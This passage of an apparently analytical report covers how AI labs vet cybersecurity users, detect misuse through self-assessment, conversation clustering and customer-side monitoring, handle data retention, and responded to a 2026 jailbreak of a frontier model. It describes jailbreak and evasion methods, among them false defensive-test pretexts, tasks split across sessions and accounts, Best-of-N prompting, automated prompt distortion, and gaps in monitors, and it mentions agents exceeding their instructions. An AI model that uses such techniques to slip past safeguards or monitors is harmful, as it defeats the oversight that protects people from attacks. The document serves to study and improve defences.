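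Many small businesses have no security staff and hire an outside firm. Anthropic's standard approval covers only an organization's own systems, so the firm needs a second approval to work for clients. Anthropic aims to decide on that approval in about a week. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars customers from using Daybreak in services for third parties and directs them to a separate partner program.

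Trusted access also works badly in an emergency for teams that haven't already joined. Alex Goller of the security company Illumio told Infosecurity Magazine that Daybreak Blue solves the problem Hugging Face's security team had when hosted models refused to help. But a team has to join before the attack to benefit. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense Access within two days, while Hugging Face needed its log analysis within hours. Anthropic counts incident response as benign but lists it among the uses of Defense Access, which suggests that ordinary users still get blocked when they try it.

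Organizations outside the United States have often had to wait longer. After the June suspension, Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organizations once the government approved. In September, Mythos 5.1 was again available only to US organizations, and Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to partners abroad.

Organizations outside the United States also got access. Before the suspension, Anthropic had added 150 organizations in 15 countries to Glasswing, bringing the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The new members included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

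In the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic said it might turn an organization away based on local laws, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities, or the risk that someone could compel the organization to hand over access. It is also more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

These concerns about misuse are sensible, but they have little to do with how much protection an applicant needs. A hospital may be refused because of its country's laws, which it cannot change, and criminals will still attack it. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which probably favors well-known firms over a small charity that only wants to protect itself. Both companies effectively decide who can use the best tools to defend themselves, and OpenAI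 says that a purchase alone cannot guarantee access.

The labs mainly reply that they are widening access as safeguards improve, and that people outside the programs benefit too. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models, and said it would provide engineers and other help to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. The free scans are valuable because volunteers maintain much of the code that everyone else depends on, but they don't help a small company secure its private code.

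In Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Reuters reported that Glasswing's vetted partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher because the figure comes from a survey of a limited number of partners. The count doesn't show how many flaws the partners would have found with other tools, or how many they fixed. Two days after the announcement, Anthropic said the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

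The published waiting times are targets rather than actual waits. In October, Anthropic aimed to respond to every application within seven business days. By December, its targets were two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though it warned that Red Team reviews were taking longer because of high demand. It sets no target for Specialized Access. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published how many applicants it rejects, how many of those rejections it later reverses, or how many approved users it has removed for abuse.

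## How do labs detect misuse after release?

Vetting a user once and checking each request separately can both miss a harmful project that runs for days or weeks. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that suspected state-sponsored attackers used Claude Code in 2025 to attempt intrusions into roughly thirty organizations. The model carried out most of the operation on its own.

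According to Anthropic's November 2025 account of the campaign, the attackers got this help by telling Claude that it was working for a security company on a defensive test and by dividing the attack into small technical tasks. Tasks such as listing the services on a server or sorting the contents of a database are routine for administrators, so a classifier that judged each task separately would have had to block a lot of ordinary work to stop the attack.

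An attacker can also spread the steps over several sessions or accounts. For the browser flaw, one account might ask for an explanation of the bug, a second for a test that confirms the fix, and a third for help changing what the test does. The testers who probed Fable 5.1 got most of their partial successes by splitting work into permitted requests in this way.

Labs also analyze conversations after the model has answered, which is called offline monitoring. Anthropic listed it alongside real-time classifiers in its May 2025 plan for protecting its models against weapons misuse. Because no user is waiting, the lab can use a slower model, read a whole conversation and compare it with the account's activity from the previous week. But the user already has the answer, so the lab can only prevent the user's next steps.

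### From a flag to a ban

The first sign of misuse can come from inside or outside the lab. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page mentions its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Automated tools do most of the initial sorting because people could read only a tiny fraction of the traffic.

Detection tools produce more flags than people can check, and most are wrong because misuse is rare. A lab can rank the flags by how serious the harm might be, so that its staff review a possible weapons project before a possible spam campaign.

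Grouping flags by account also helps, because five flags on one account are much stronger evidence of misuse than five flags spread across five accounts. Suppose an honest customer has 100 conversations a day, and the monitor wrongly flags each with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the customer gets five or more flags on only about 0.3% of days. A scammer who has 20 harmful conversations a day, each with an 80% chance of being flagged, gets about 16 flags a day.

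Real errors are not independent, though. A security tester whose normal work resembles an attack may also collect 16 false flags in a day, so a person should review the account before the lab bans it. Grouping by account also fails when an attacker makes only a few requests from each of many accounts. The lab then has to look for patterns the accounts share, such as the same unusual instructions or the same target.

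Anthropic's investigators review what the user was doing and how, and try to identify who is behind it if the evidence allows. They then ban the accounts involved. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts that its automated safeguards and investigators had identified as breaking the cybersecurity parts of its usage policy.

A banned attacker can open another account or switch to another company's model, so the lab also tries to use what it learned to improve its safeguards. Anthropic concluded from its analysis of those 832 accounts that the most dangerous users now stood out for how they organized AI tools into an operation rather than for their technical skill. It updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk users and extended its probes to cover the behavior it had found. Anthropic says its safeguards staff may also respond to flagged answers by working with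 the training teams to adjust how they reward the model's answers, or by changing the standing instructions that a released model receives.

### Summaries of many conversations

To find a kind of misuse nobody has thought to look for, a lab needs an overview of how people use its model. Reading random conversations would be slow and intrude on customers' privacy. In December 2024, Anthropic published a description of Clio, a system that produces such an overview without requiring people to read many conversations.

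Clio first has a Claude model extract a few attributes from each conversation, such as its topic. It then groups conversations with similar meanings, and Claude writes a title and a short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that contain too few users or conversations and arranges the rest in a hierarchy. An analyst can start with a broad subject and move down to narrower ones without opening a transcript.

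Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam to influence search engines. No single conversation broke the company's rules, but the accounts used similar prompts, and this pattern became visible once Clio grouped the conversations. Clio also revealed false positives, such as conversations about combat in the game Dungeons & Dragons that the safety classifiers had wrongly flagged as violent.

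Clio's minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare events. A single person asking about a dangerous pathogen may never appear in Clio's overview, although that may be the user the lab most wants to find. A lab also can't close an account based on an anonymous summary alone, so Anthropic let a small number of authorized staff trace Clio's groups back to individual accounts for safety investigations.

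Anthropic adapted the idea for models that operate a computer by clicking and typing. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a system that summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. For example, one click on an advertisement is harmless, but a summary of an account's day might show thousands of clicks on the same advertiser's links. The researchers called this early work with room to improve.

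By late 2026, Anthropic was also collecting a short safety verdict on each conversation from the model that had taken part in it.

### Asking the model about its own conversation

Anthropic calls this method self-assessment. After Claude responds, the system gives it a short instruction to reflect on the conversation's safety. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence explaining the verdict. The user sees none of this, and it does not become part of the later conversation, according to a Chinese press account, 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026).

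Self-assessment takes little compute because Claude can reuse work it has already done. While a language model processes a conversation, it stores intermediate results for every token in memory (the KV cache) so that it does not have to calculate them again. A separate monitoring model would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning, while Claude only has to process the new instruction and write a few tokens.

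凤凰网 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computing needed for real traffic. Anthropic's most efficient weapons classifiers add a similar amount, roughly 1%, but self-assessment covers many more kinds of harm, including fraud and child abuse.

Anthropic trained Claude for this task in two stages. First, Claude learned to imitate example verdicts that a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote after reading the full safety rules. This stage trained Claude to produce only the verdicts, so it did not learn to reproduce the harmful requests in the examples. Second, reinforcement learning rewarded Claude for using the right format, flagging the right conversations, naming the right category and subcategory of harm, correctly reporting whether it had refused, and setting a priority close to the stronger model's.

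Zhang and colleagues compared Fable 5's labels with those of a stronger classifier, a model given written instructions for judging conversations. Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that the classifier labeled potentially harmful and 94% of those it labeled high priority, with a false-positive rate of 1%.

These figures measure agreement with another AI system, so they do not measure what share of real misuse Anthropic finds. Suppose 100 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them. If self-assessment flags 78% of those 80, it finds about 62. It might find all of the other 20 or none, so the true share could be from 62% to 82%. The false-positive rate has the same weakness, because a harmful conversation that only Fable 5 flagged would count as a false positive. Some agreement is also to be expected, since Claude learned the task from a stronger Claude model.

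The researchers also tested whether Claude had merely memorized the categories in its training. They removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, then tested the model on the missing category. It flagged almost as many cases as before, and for fraud it still caught at least 80%. This is encouraging because a lab cannot write training examples for a kind of misuse it has not yet seen.

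The method works much better with more capable models. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest flagged about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, both at a 1% false-positive rate. The 96% is well above Fable 5's 78%, so the two results probably come from different tests. If the pattern holds across Anthropic's products, self-assessment offers less protection on Haiku, its smallest model, which criminals also use.

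Each night, the system groups the day's flags by organization and sends accounts with several high-priority flags to the safety team. Anthropic does not use the verdicts to block answers. When its researchers tried blocking, attackers' success rate fell only from 79% to 54%, because blocked attackers knew to try a different wording.

The verdicts can also account for permission. An administrator can add a note to the hidden instruction saying that a user is allowed to look for flaws in a particular open-source system. Claude then lets work on that system pass and flags attacks on anything else. This partly fills a gap in trusted access, where a lab may know who a tester is but not which systems the tester is allowed to attack, though it still relies on the note being true.

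### Can a model judge a conversation it took part in?

A user who has talked Claude into helping with something harmful may also have convinced it that the request is harmless. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, the software developer O’Shei (2026) calls this a circular dependency. A small separate monitor understands less, but the user has not spent the conversation persuading it.

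Anthropic responds, in part, that self-assessment improves as its models do. That is a good answer to the worry that Claude might misunderstand a complicated conversation, but a weaker one to O'Shei's objection. A more capable model could still believe someone who falsely claims to be running a defensive test, as Claude did in the 2025 spying campaign.

The more convincing part of the answer is that Zhang and colleagues describe Claude's verdict as preliminary and use it as one layer among several. A separate classifier or an outside report can therefore still flag a case that Claude misjudges. O'Shei also expects customers to combine self-assessment with fixed controls that the model cannot override.

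Some evidence suggests that a model can recognize harm in a request and still answer it. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* compared commercial monitoring products with a general frontier model that researchers simply asked to check the inputs. The general model did significantly better, but it often answered questions it had flagged as harmful. This is a problem for refusals, but it helps self-assessment, which depends on Claude noticing afterwards what it should have declined.

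A direct test of the objection would use only conversations in which Claude helped with the harmful request. When Claude refused, it had already detected the problem, so a correct verdict on those conversations is weak evidence.

Claude can also miss the same harms as the model that taught it. If Mythos Preview did not recognize a new type of fraud as harmful, its examples could not teach Claude to recognize it. A model that deliberately deceived people in its answers might also give deceptive verdicts, which limits how much the method can help with the model's own misbehavior.

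### What monitoring has found

Anthropic detected suspicious activity from the 2025 spying campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them. It also warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had already succeeded in a small number of cases, so monitoring limited the damage but did not prevent it. Anthropic later expanded its detection tools and developed better classifiers for this kind of attack.

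Anthropic has used self-assessment since June 2026 and has found large-scale misuse that its other methods missed. According to 凤凰网, one investigation found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single API customer. Anthropic passed the evidence to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organization that receives such reports. In September, the company used self-assessment to find a group that was using Claude Code to write scripts for large-scale scams in which criminals win a victim's trust before taking their money.

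The new method's results are good, but they also show how much the earlier monitoring could miss. A customer with 100,000 serious violations should be one of the easier cases to find once someone groups the flags by account.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include hacking, fraud, surveillance, influence campaigns and attempts to misuse biology. CyberScoop also mentions an exploit workshop run by Chinese undergraduates.

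In one case, a group that Anthropic linked to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents rewrote the malware until the products no longer recognized it. The group also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, which let it redirect guests to its own servers.

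Anthropic describes the group's methods in enough detail for other defenders to use, but does not say what first drew its attention, how long the group had been using Claude, or which safeguard it changed as a result. It says only that in every case it disrupted the activity, strengthened its safeguards and, where appropriate, shared what it knew with the authorities and other companies. We therefore can't tell from this case how quickly Anthropic's monitoring works.

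In one case involving suspected members of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, an attacker stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organizations. This gives some idea of how long a lab might have to detect such misuse. To the lab, the account would look like an established business customer whose behavior had suddenly changed, so comparing the account's activity with its past could be more useful than examining any single request.

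Other steps were much faster. One intruder went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A nightly review could catch the three-week operation, but it would usually come too late to stop an intrusion that fast, even if the lab acted on every flag the next morning. Offline monitoring alone is therefore no longer enough for the fastest intrusions.

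All but one of the cases in the report involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The exception, which involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, was an attempt to copy a model's abilities through distillation. Anthropic notes that Fable and Mythos-class models have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. Those safeguards may well explain part of the difference, but the public could use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months covered. Attackers may also have preferred models that blocked less, and some misuse may have gone unnoticed.

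The report cannot tell us how common misuse is, either, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases.

OpenAI publishes similar reports. In February 2026, it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who had asked ChatGPT to plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. The user later asked for help editing progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help on the plan. OpenAI banned the account. A refused request can be a useful lead, and a lab that stops monitoring a user after a refusal may miss what the user does next.

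### OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's customers

When customers use GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI has to watch for customers who may want to cause harm and for the model itself, which may do something an honest customer never asked for. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers both problems under external deployment, which it describes as protecting "against misuse and misalignment at scale". Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) also separates customers' use of Astra from the company's own use of its models.

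When the monitor detects that Astra has overstepped its instructions, pausing the task for the customer's review makes sense, since an honest customer also wants to prevent the damage. For misuse, OpenAI has to restrict the account or block the answer, because asking a malicious customer for approval would achieve nothing.

Astra's stricter limits for higher-risk accounts also let OpenAI act on suspicion without banning anyone. At Anthropic, the safety team makes a decision after a nightly review. OpenAI's approach can work faster against a repeat attacker, but a mistaken suspicion may affect an honest customer's work before a person has reviewed the case.

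OpenAI's monitoring after release can also influence its later decisions about its models. OpenAI lists this monitoring among the sources for its risk assessments, along with tests of the model and advice from outside experts. If OpenAI finds customers using a model for attacks that the tests did not predict, it can revise its risk assessment while the model is still on the market.

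## Can a lab monitor misuse without keeping customers' data?

Some business customers use AI under a zero data retention agreement, which means the lab does not store their prompts and answers. A classifier can still check each request while the lab's computers process it, but the lab cannot compare that request with requests from last week unless someone else has kept them.

A lab that doesn't keep customers' data can miss an attack split into innocent-looking steps. It can also miss Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one gets through. A classifier that reads one request at a time can't detect the repetition that would reveal the attack.

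Many companies have good reasons to refuse to let a lab store their data. Banks, law firms and drug makers handle material that only certain people may see, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A company that lets another firm hold its data may also have to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* lists these objections, which Anthropic heard after it began requiring storage.

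### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all Fable and Mythos traffic for 30 days, a rule that now also covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out. These customers could keep zero retention for older Claude models by using the new ones in a separate workspace. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored.

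Anthropic may use the data only for safety, not to train new Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of its staff can read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and they cannot change the log that records their access.

Anthropic keeps data for longer than 30 days only if its safety systems have flagged the data or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. An honest customer's conversation can therefore be kept longer if those systems flag it by mistake.

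When customers reach Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform, the data stays in the cloud provider's environment. When they use Claude Platform on AWS (Amazon's cloud business), a separate product, Anthropic handles the data. Customers had to agree to the change before they could use the new models. AWS's documentation for Bedrock listed sharing data with the model's provider as the only setting allowed for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and AWS blocked requests from customers who had chosen another setting.

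### How customers reacted

The day after the launch, Microsoft, which resells Claude through its own cloud, reportedly told its employees not to use Fable 5 for work, according to *Zero, with an asterisk*. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that businesses found it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information.

*Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* quotes endorsements of the rule from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Stripe's security chief praised Anthropic's openness about how it handled the data. But in September Stripe welcomed the chance to keep its conversation logs in its own cloud account, so its support for monitoring did not mean it preferred that Anthropic hold the data.

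In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data-retention rule would be unpopular and could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same. It still called retention essential for stopping attacks spread over many requests. A week later, OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to look for such attacks without itself keeping customers' data.

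### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. It designed the system with more than 100 customers and a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks. Under the system, the customer rather than Anthropic stores and reviews the conversations.

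The customer stores its prompts and Claude's answers in its own cloud account, encrypts them with its own keys and decides which of its staff may open them. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data is in the customer's account.

An automated system then analyzes a rolling window of this traffic, adding new conversations as old ones drop out. It looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs that someone has stolen a customer's login or key. It can also detect an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database.

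When the system finds a suspicious pattern, it creates an alert that Anthropic calls a Safety Case (unrelated to the safety arguments of the same name that labs write before a release). The alert contains no prompts or answers. The customer's security team can collect the alert from its cloud storage or feed it into its existing software for tracking security alerts, then look up the conversations in its own records and decide what to do.

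Anthropic's staff do not have to review anything and cannot read the conversations. But the customer's keys do not hide the conversations from the monitoring software, which has to read them to find a pattern. Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, welcomes the arrangement in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, and said in Anthropic's announcement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

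That description fits customers who get Claude directly from Anthropic. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud provider runs the check and keeps all the data in its own environment. In its announcement, Anthropic said flags go directly to the customer and did not mention receiving a copy or count of them.

A customer can separately choose to use its own storage, its own keys and fully automated review, so it could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers see flagged conversations. Anthropic does not charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider to store and move the data.

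### From announcement to public beta

Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases and make it broadly available later in the fall. It reached public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, November 24, 2026). At that point it did not work on Microsoft's cloud, and eligible organizations had yet to receive instructions for joining.

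In the meantime, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this permission to a customer's own internal business applications, although some products built on Claude may also offer it to their business customers. The permission covers Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 but not the Mythos models, so headlines about Anthropic dropping its rule for Mythos overstated the change. The 30-day rule remains the default for customers without it.

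The interim permission weakens misuse monitoring. Only weeks after calling retention essential, Anthropic gave it up for some customers before the replacement was ready. Until those customers switch to the new system, nobody checks their stored conversations for attacks spread over time unless they do it themselves.

Anthropic limits the risk by choosing who is eligible and by running its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems on all traffic. It can also withdraw the permission, including in response to misuse. An attack is less likely to come from a bank's internal application than from an account anyone can open. But choosing trustworthy customers does not help if someone steals one of their keys, and Anthropic says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for unusual behavior.

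### When the customer reviews the flags

The customer may be the best reviewer when a key is stolen or an agent behaves badly. A bank knows whether its staff were testing a server last night, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to guess. The bank also wants to stop the thief and can cancel the key itself. In the ShinyHunters case, an attacker used a company's stolen key for about three weeks, and an early alert to that company might have shortened the misuse.

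An attack spread over several customers is harder to detect. Suppose the system raises an alert after five suspicious steps, and an attacker with keys stolen from five companies takes two steps through each. A lab that held all the traffic would see ten steps, but each company's records would contain only two, too few to raise an alert.

Anthropic promises monitoring "across time and accounts" but has not made clear whether it can connect one customer's traffic with another's. Doing so would be especially hard where the cloud provider runs the check and the data never leaves its environment.

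Even under ordinary zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, though not the conversations. Anthropic might notice if several customers set off the same classifier on the same night, but it would miss the ten steps if each looked harmless enough to pass the classifiers.

A bigger weakness is misuse by the customer itself. If a company's owners are running a scam, an alert sent to the company warns the people it should catch. They can ignore it, or learn from it which behavior to avoid. Anthropic saw a similar problem when it tried to use Claude's own safety verdicts to block requests and attackers changed their wording. Dishonest administrators might also delete records from storage they control before the system analyzes them.

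Anthropic's best answer is that its real-time safeguards do not depend on the customer's cooperation. They can still stop an openly harmful request from a dishonest company, but they are much weaker against a company that splits its work into innocent-looking tasks, which was the reason for keeping data. Choosing customers carefully therefore matters more under this system than under the 30-day rule, which lets Anthropic's reviewers look into a suspicious customer without asking it.

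It is less clear whether customer review is slower. Anthropic's own system groups flags once a night, while a large bank may have security staff on duty around the clock and software that responds to alerts immediately. A small company might not open a weekend alert until Monday, and one of the intrusions Anthropic described took only about three hours. Anthropic does not appear to have published how quickly the new system raises an alert or how long its rolling window is.

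The length of the window also depends on how long customers keep their records, which they store under their own retention policies, according to The Stack. If a policy allowed deletion after a week, the system could never analyze all of a three-week operation at once.

Anthropic also loses data it could use to improve its safeguards. One purpose of the 30-day rule was to find harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked by mistake, but Anthropic does not use conversations under the new system to train its models or classifiers. Banks and hospitals could keep having the same harmless requests blocked unless they report the errors.

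### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI normally keeps API logs for up to 30 days to monitor for abuse, and these may include prompts and answers. Approved business customers can use the API with zero data retention, and OpenAI has no general rule that excludes its strongest models from this exception.

OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's new system is Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed on August 19 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and now includes among the options in its terms. Automated software looks for patterns across a customer's related conversations, which stay in storage that the customer controls.

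When the software finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI gets only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account. The customer may then share conversations to appeal or to help with an investigation.

This works better against a dishonest customer than alerting only the customer, because OpenAI can restrict the account even if the customer says nothing. But OpenAI may have to decide whether to do so without seeing what happened. An honest security team that triggers a serious alert could lose access and then have to disclose confidential work to get it back.

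OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models. It can then apply either of the last two arrangements in this table.

| Terms | Where prompts and answers are kept | Can the lab's staff read them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Yes, approved reviewers can, for example after a flag |
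| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account | No, if the customer chooses fully automated review |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention | Nowhere after processing | No |
| OpenAI, Zero Data Retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | No |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags them | Yes |

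As an exception to all of its terms, OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because US law requires it to report such material.

Safety Retention is meant for investigating or preventing severe risks, but OpenAI must notify the customer in writing before starting it. The notice is fair to an honest company with confidentiality duties, but it also warns a dishonest one that OpenAI is about to start reading its flagged conversations. OpenAI cannot recover earlier conversations that it did not keep. Under Anthropic's 30-day rule, those conversations would still be available.

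Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer. Since he said this in August, Anthropic has moved most of the way to OpenAI's position for customers who join its new system.

Gogia considered the design feasible but hard to verify. A customer has to trust that only the monitoring software reads its conversations, and that the software reports no more than the lab promised. One possible remedy is remote attestation, in which a computer gives cryptographic evidence of which program it is running. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali proposes combining attestation with encryption and hardware that protects data during processing, but lists software updates and appeals among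 the remaining problems. A lab has to update its monitoring as attackers change their methods, and after each update the customer needs new evidence that the program still does only what the customer agreed to.

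## What happens when someone gets past a safeguard?

Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks in its models. When a lab learns of one, it has to judge how much harm the jailbreak allows, then decide whether to patch the safeguard, restrict the model or withdraw it. In June 2026, the US government forced that decision on Anthropic three days after Fable 5 came out, while they still disagreed about how serious the problem was.

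### From Amazon's report to the suspension

Soon after Fable 5 launched on June 9, Amazon's researchers got it to find several software flaws and write one exploit demonstration despite its cybersecurity safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised the matter with the White House. According to The Decoder, executives from other technology companies also brought concerns to senior officials.

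Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. A source familiar with Anthropic told the magazine that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before then about a national security threat. The Decoder reported that the White House acted after Anthropic refused to withdraw the model voluntarily. President Trump approved the decision, according to a Wall Street Journal account summarized in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

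The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on June 12, barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without government approval, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls this the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

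Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Willison (2026) describes running a script that sent the model a short message every minute. The model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m.

The order also covered Mythos 5, even though its users needed no jailbreak because Anthropic had already removed the cybersecurity safeguards for them. Organizations that used it to defend their systems therefore lost access. The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

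### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic's main evidence was that less capable models could do the same. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, found the same flaws, and even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit demonstration.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has advised the US government on cybersecurity, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the researchers had asked questions any defender might ask, and that the government's response "seems way out of line". Fortune (2026), relying on her account, described the technique as simple. Moussouris is well qualified to judge, though Anthropic chose her as a reviewer.

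Officials did not accept this argument and maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Fortune (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the severity as contested and notes that the administration called the source of the report a "highly credible trusted partner".

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, later defended the order before Congress. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the government had based it on its evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. When asked whether his agency had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's center for testing AI models. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order, because the law did not require them to.

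The government does not appear to have published that evaluation. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the fix and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". We have only Anthropic's word for this, and strong safeguards can still have a serious hole. But the researchers' reported agreement makes the government's public case harder to understand.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models covers only the answers in Amazon's report, so it is little help in judging what else the technique could have unlocked. A better test would use the same technique on flaws that weaker models cannot find, but Anthropic did not report running one. This gap is the best argument for the government's caution, but it is a stronger reason for an urgent test than for a ban that took effect the same evening.

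Anthropic's account also became less favorable to the company. On June 12, Anthropic said it had seen the technique find a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account on June 30 added the exploit demonstration.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic worked with the government to train the classifier that came with Fable 5's return. The classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time, but that rate does not measure how well it stops other jailbreaks. Anthropic said that in the few cases where the technique gets through, the model might still give information, but without enough detail to help an attacker.

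Anthropic did not publish how many more harmless coding requests the new classifier flagged, so outsiders cannot tell how much it cost programmers.

It is also unclear how much protection the classifier added, because Opus 4.8, which takes over blocked requests, could give the same answers. For the cases in Amazon's report, the fix may have changed little except which model answered. The fix helps more if the technique would also have worked on flaws that only Fable 5 could find. Anthropic also needed the government to lift the controls, so the fix may have been worthwhile for the company even if it stopped few attackers.

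A patch for one technique also won't protect a model for long if attackers can easily find another. CNAS describes an automated method that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, developed in February 2026. It starts with harmful prompts distorted so heavily that some get past the safeguards. It then reduces the distortion step by step, changing the attack text so that as many prompts as possible still get through. The attacker needs to see only whether the model answers, not its weights. But the method probably takes many attempts, which gives a lab that monitors use a chance to detect it.

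Later testing suggests that Fable 5's safeguards were strong overall. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested whether four models' safeguards would stop them from helping with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. The safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300.

### A scale for rating jailbreaks

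If governments allowed only models that nobody could jailbreak, labs might never release a model. Labs and officials therefore need a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it had been working on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first.

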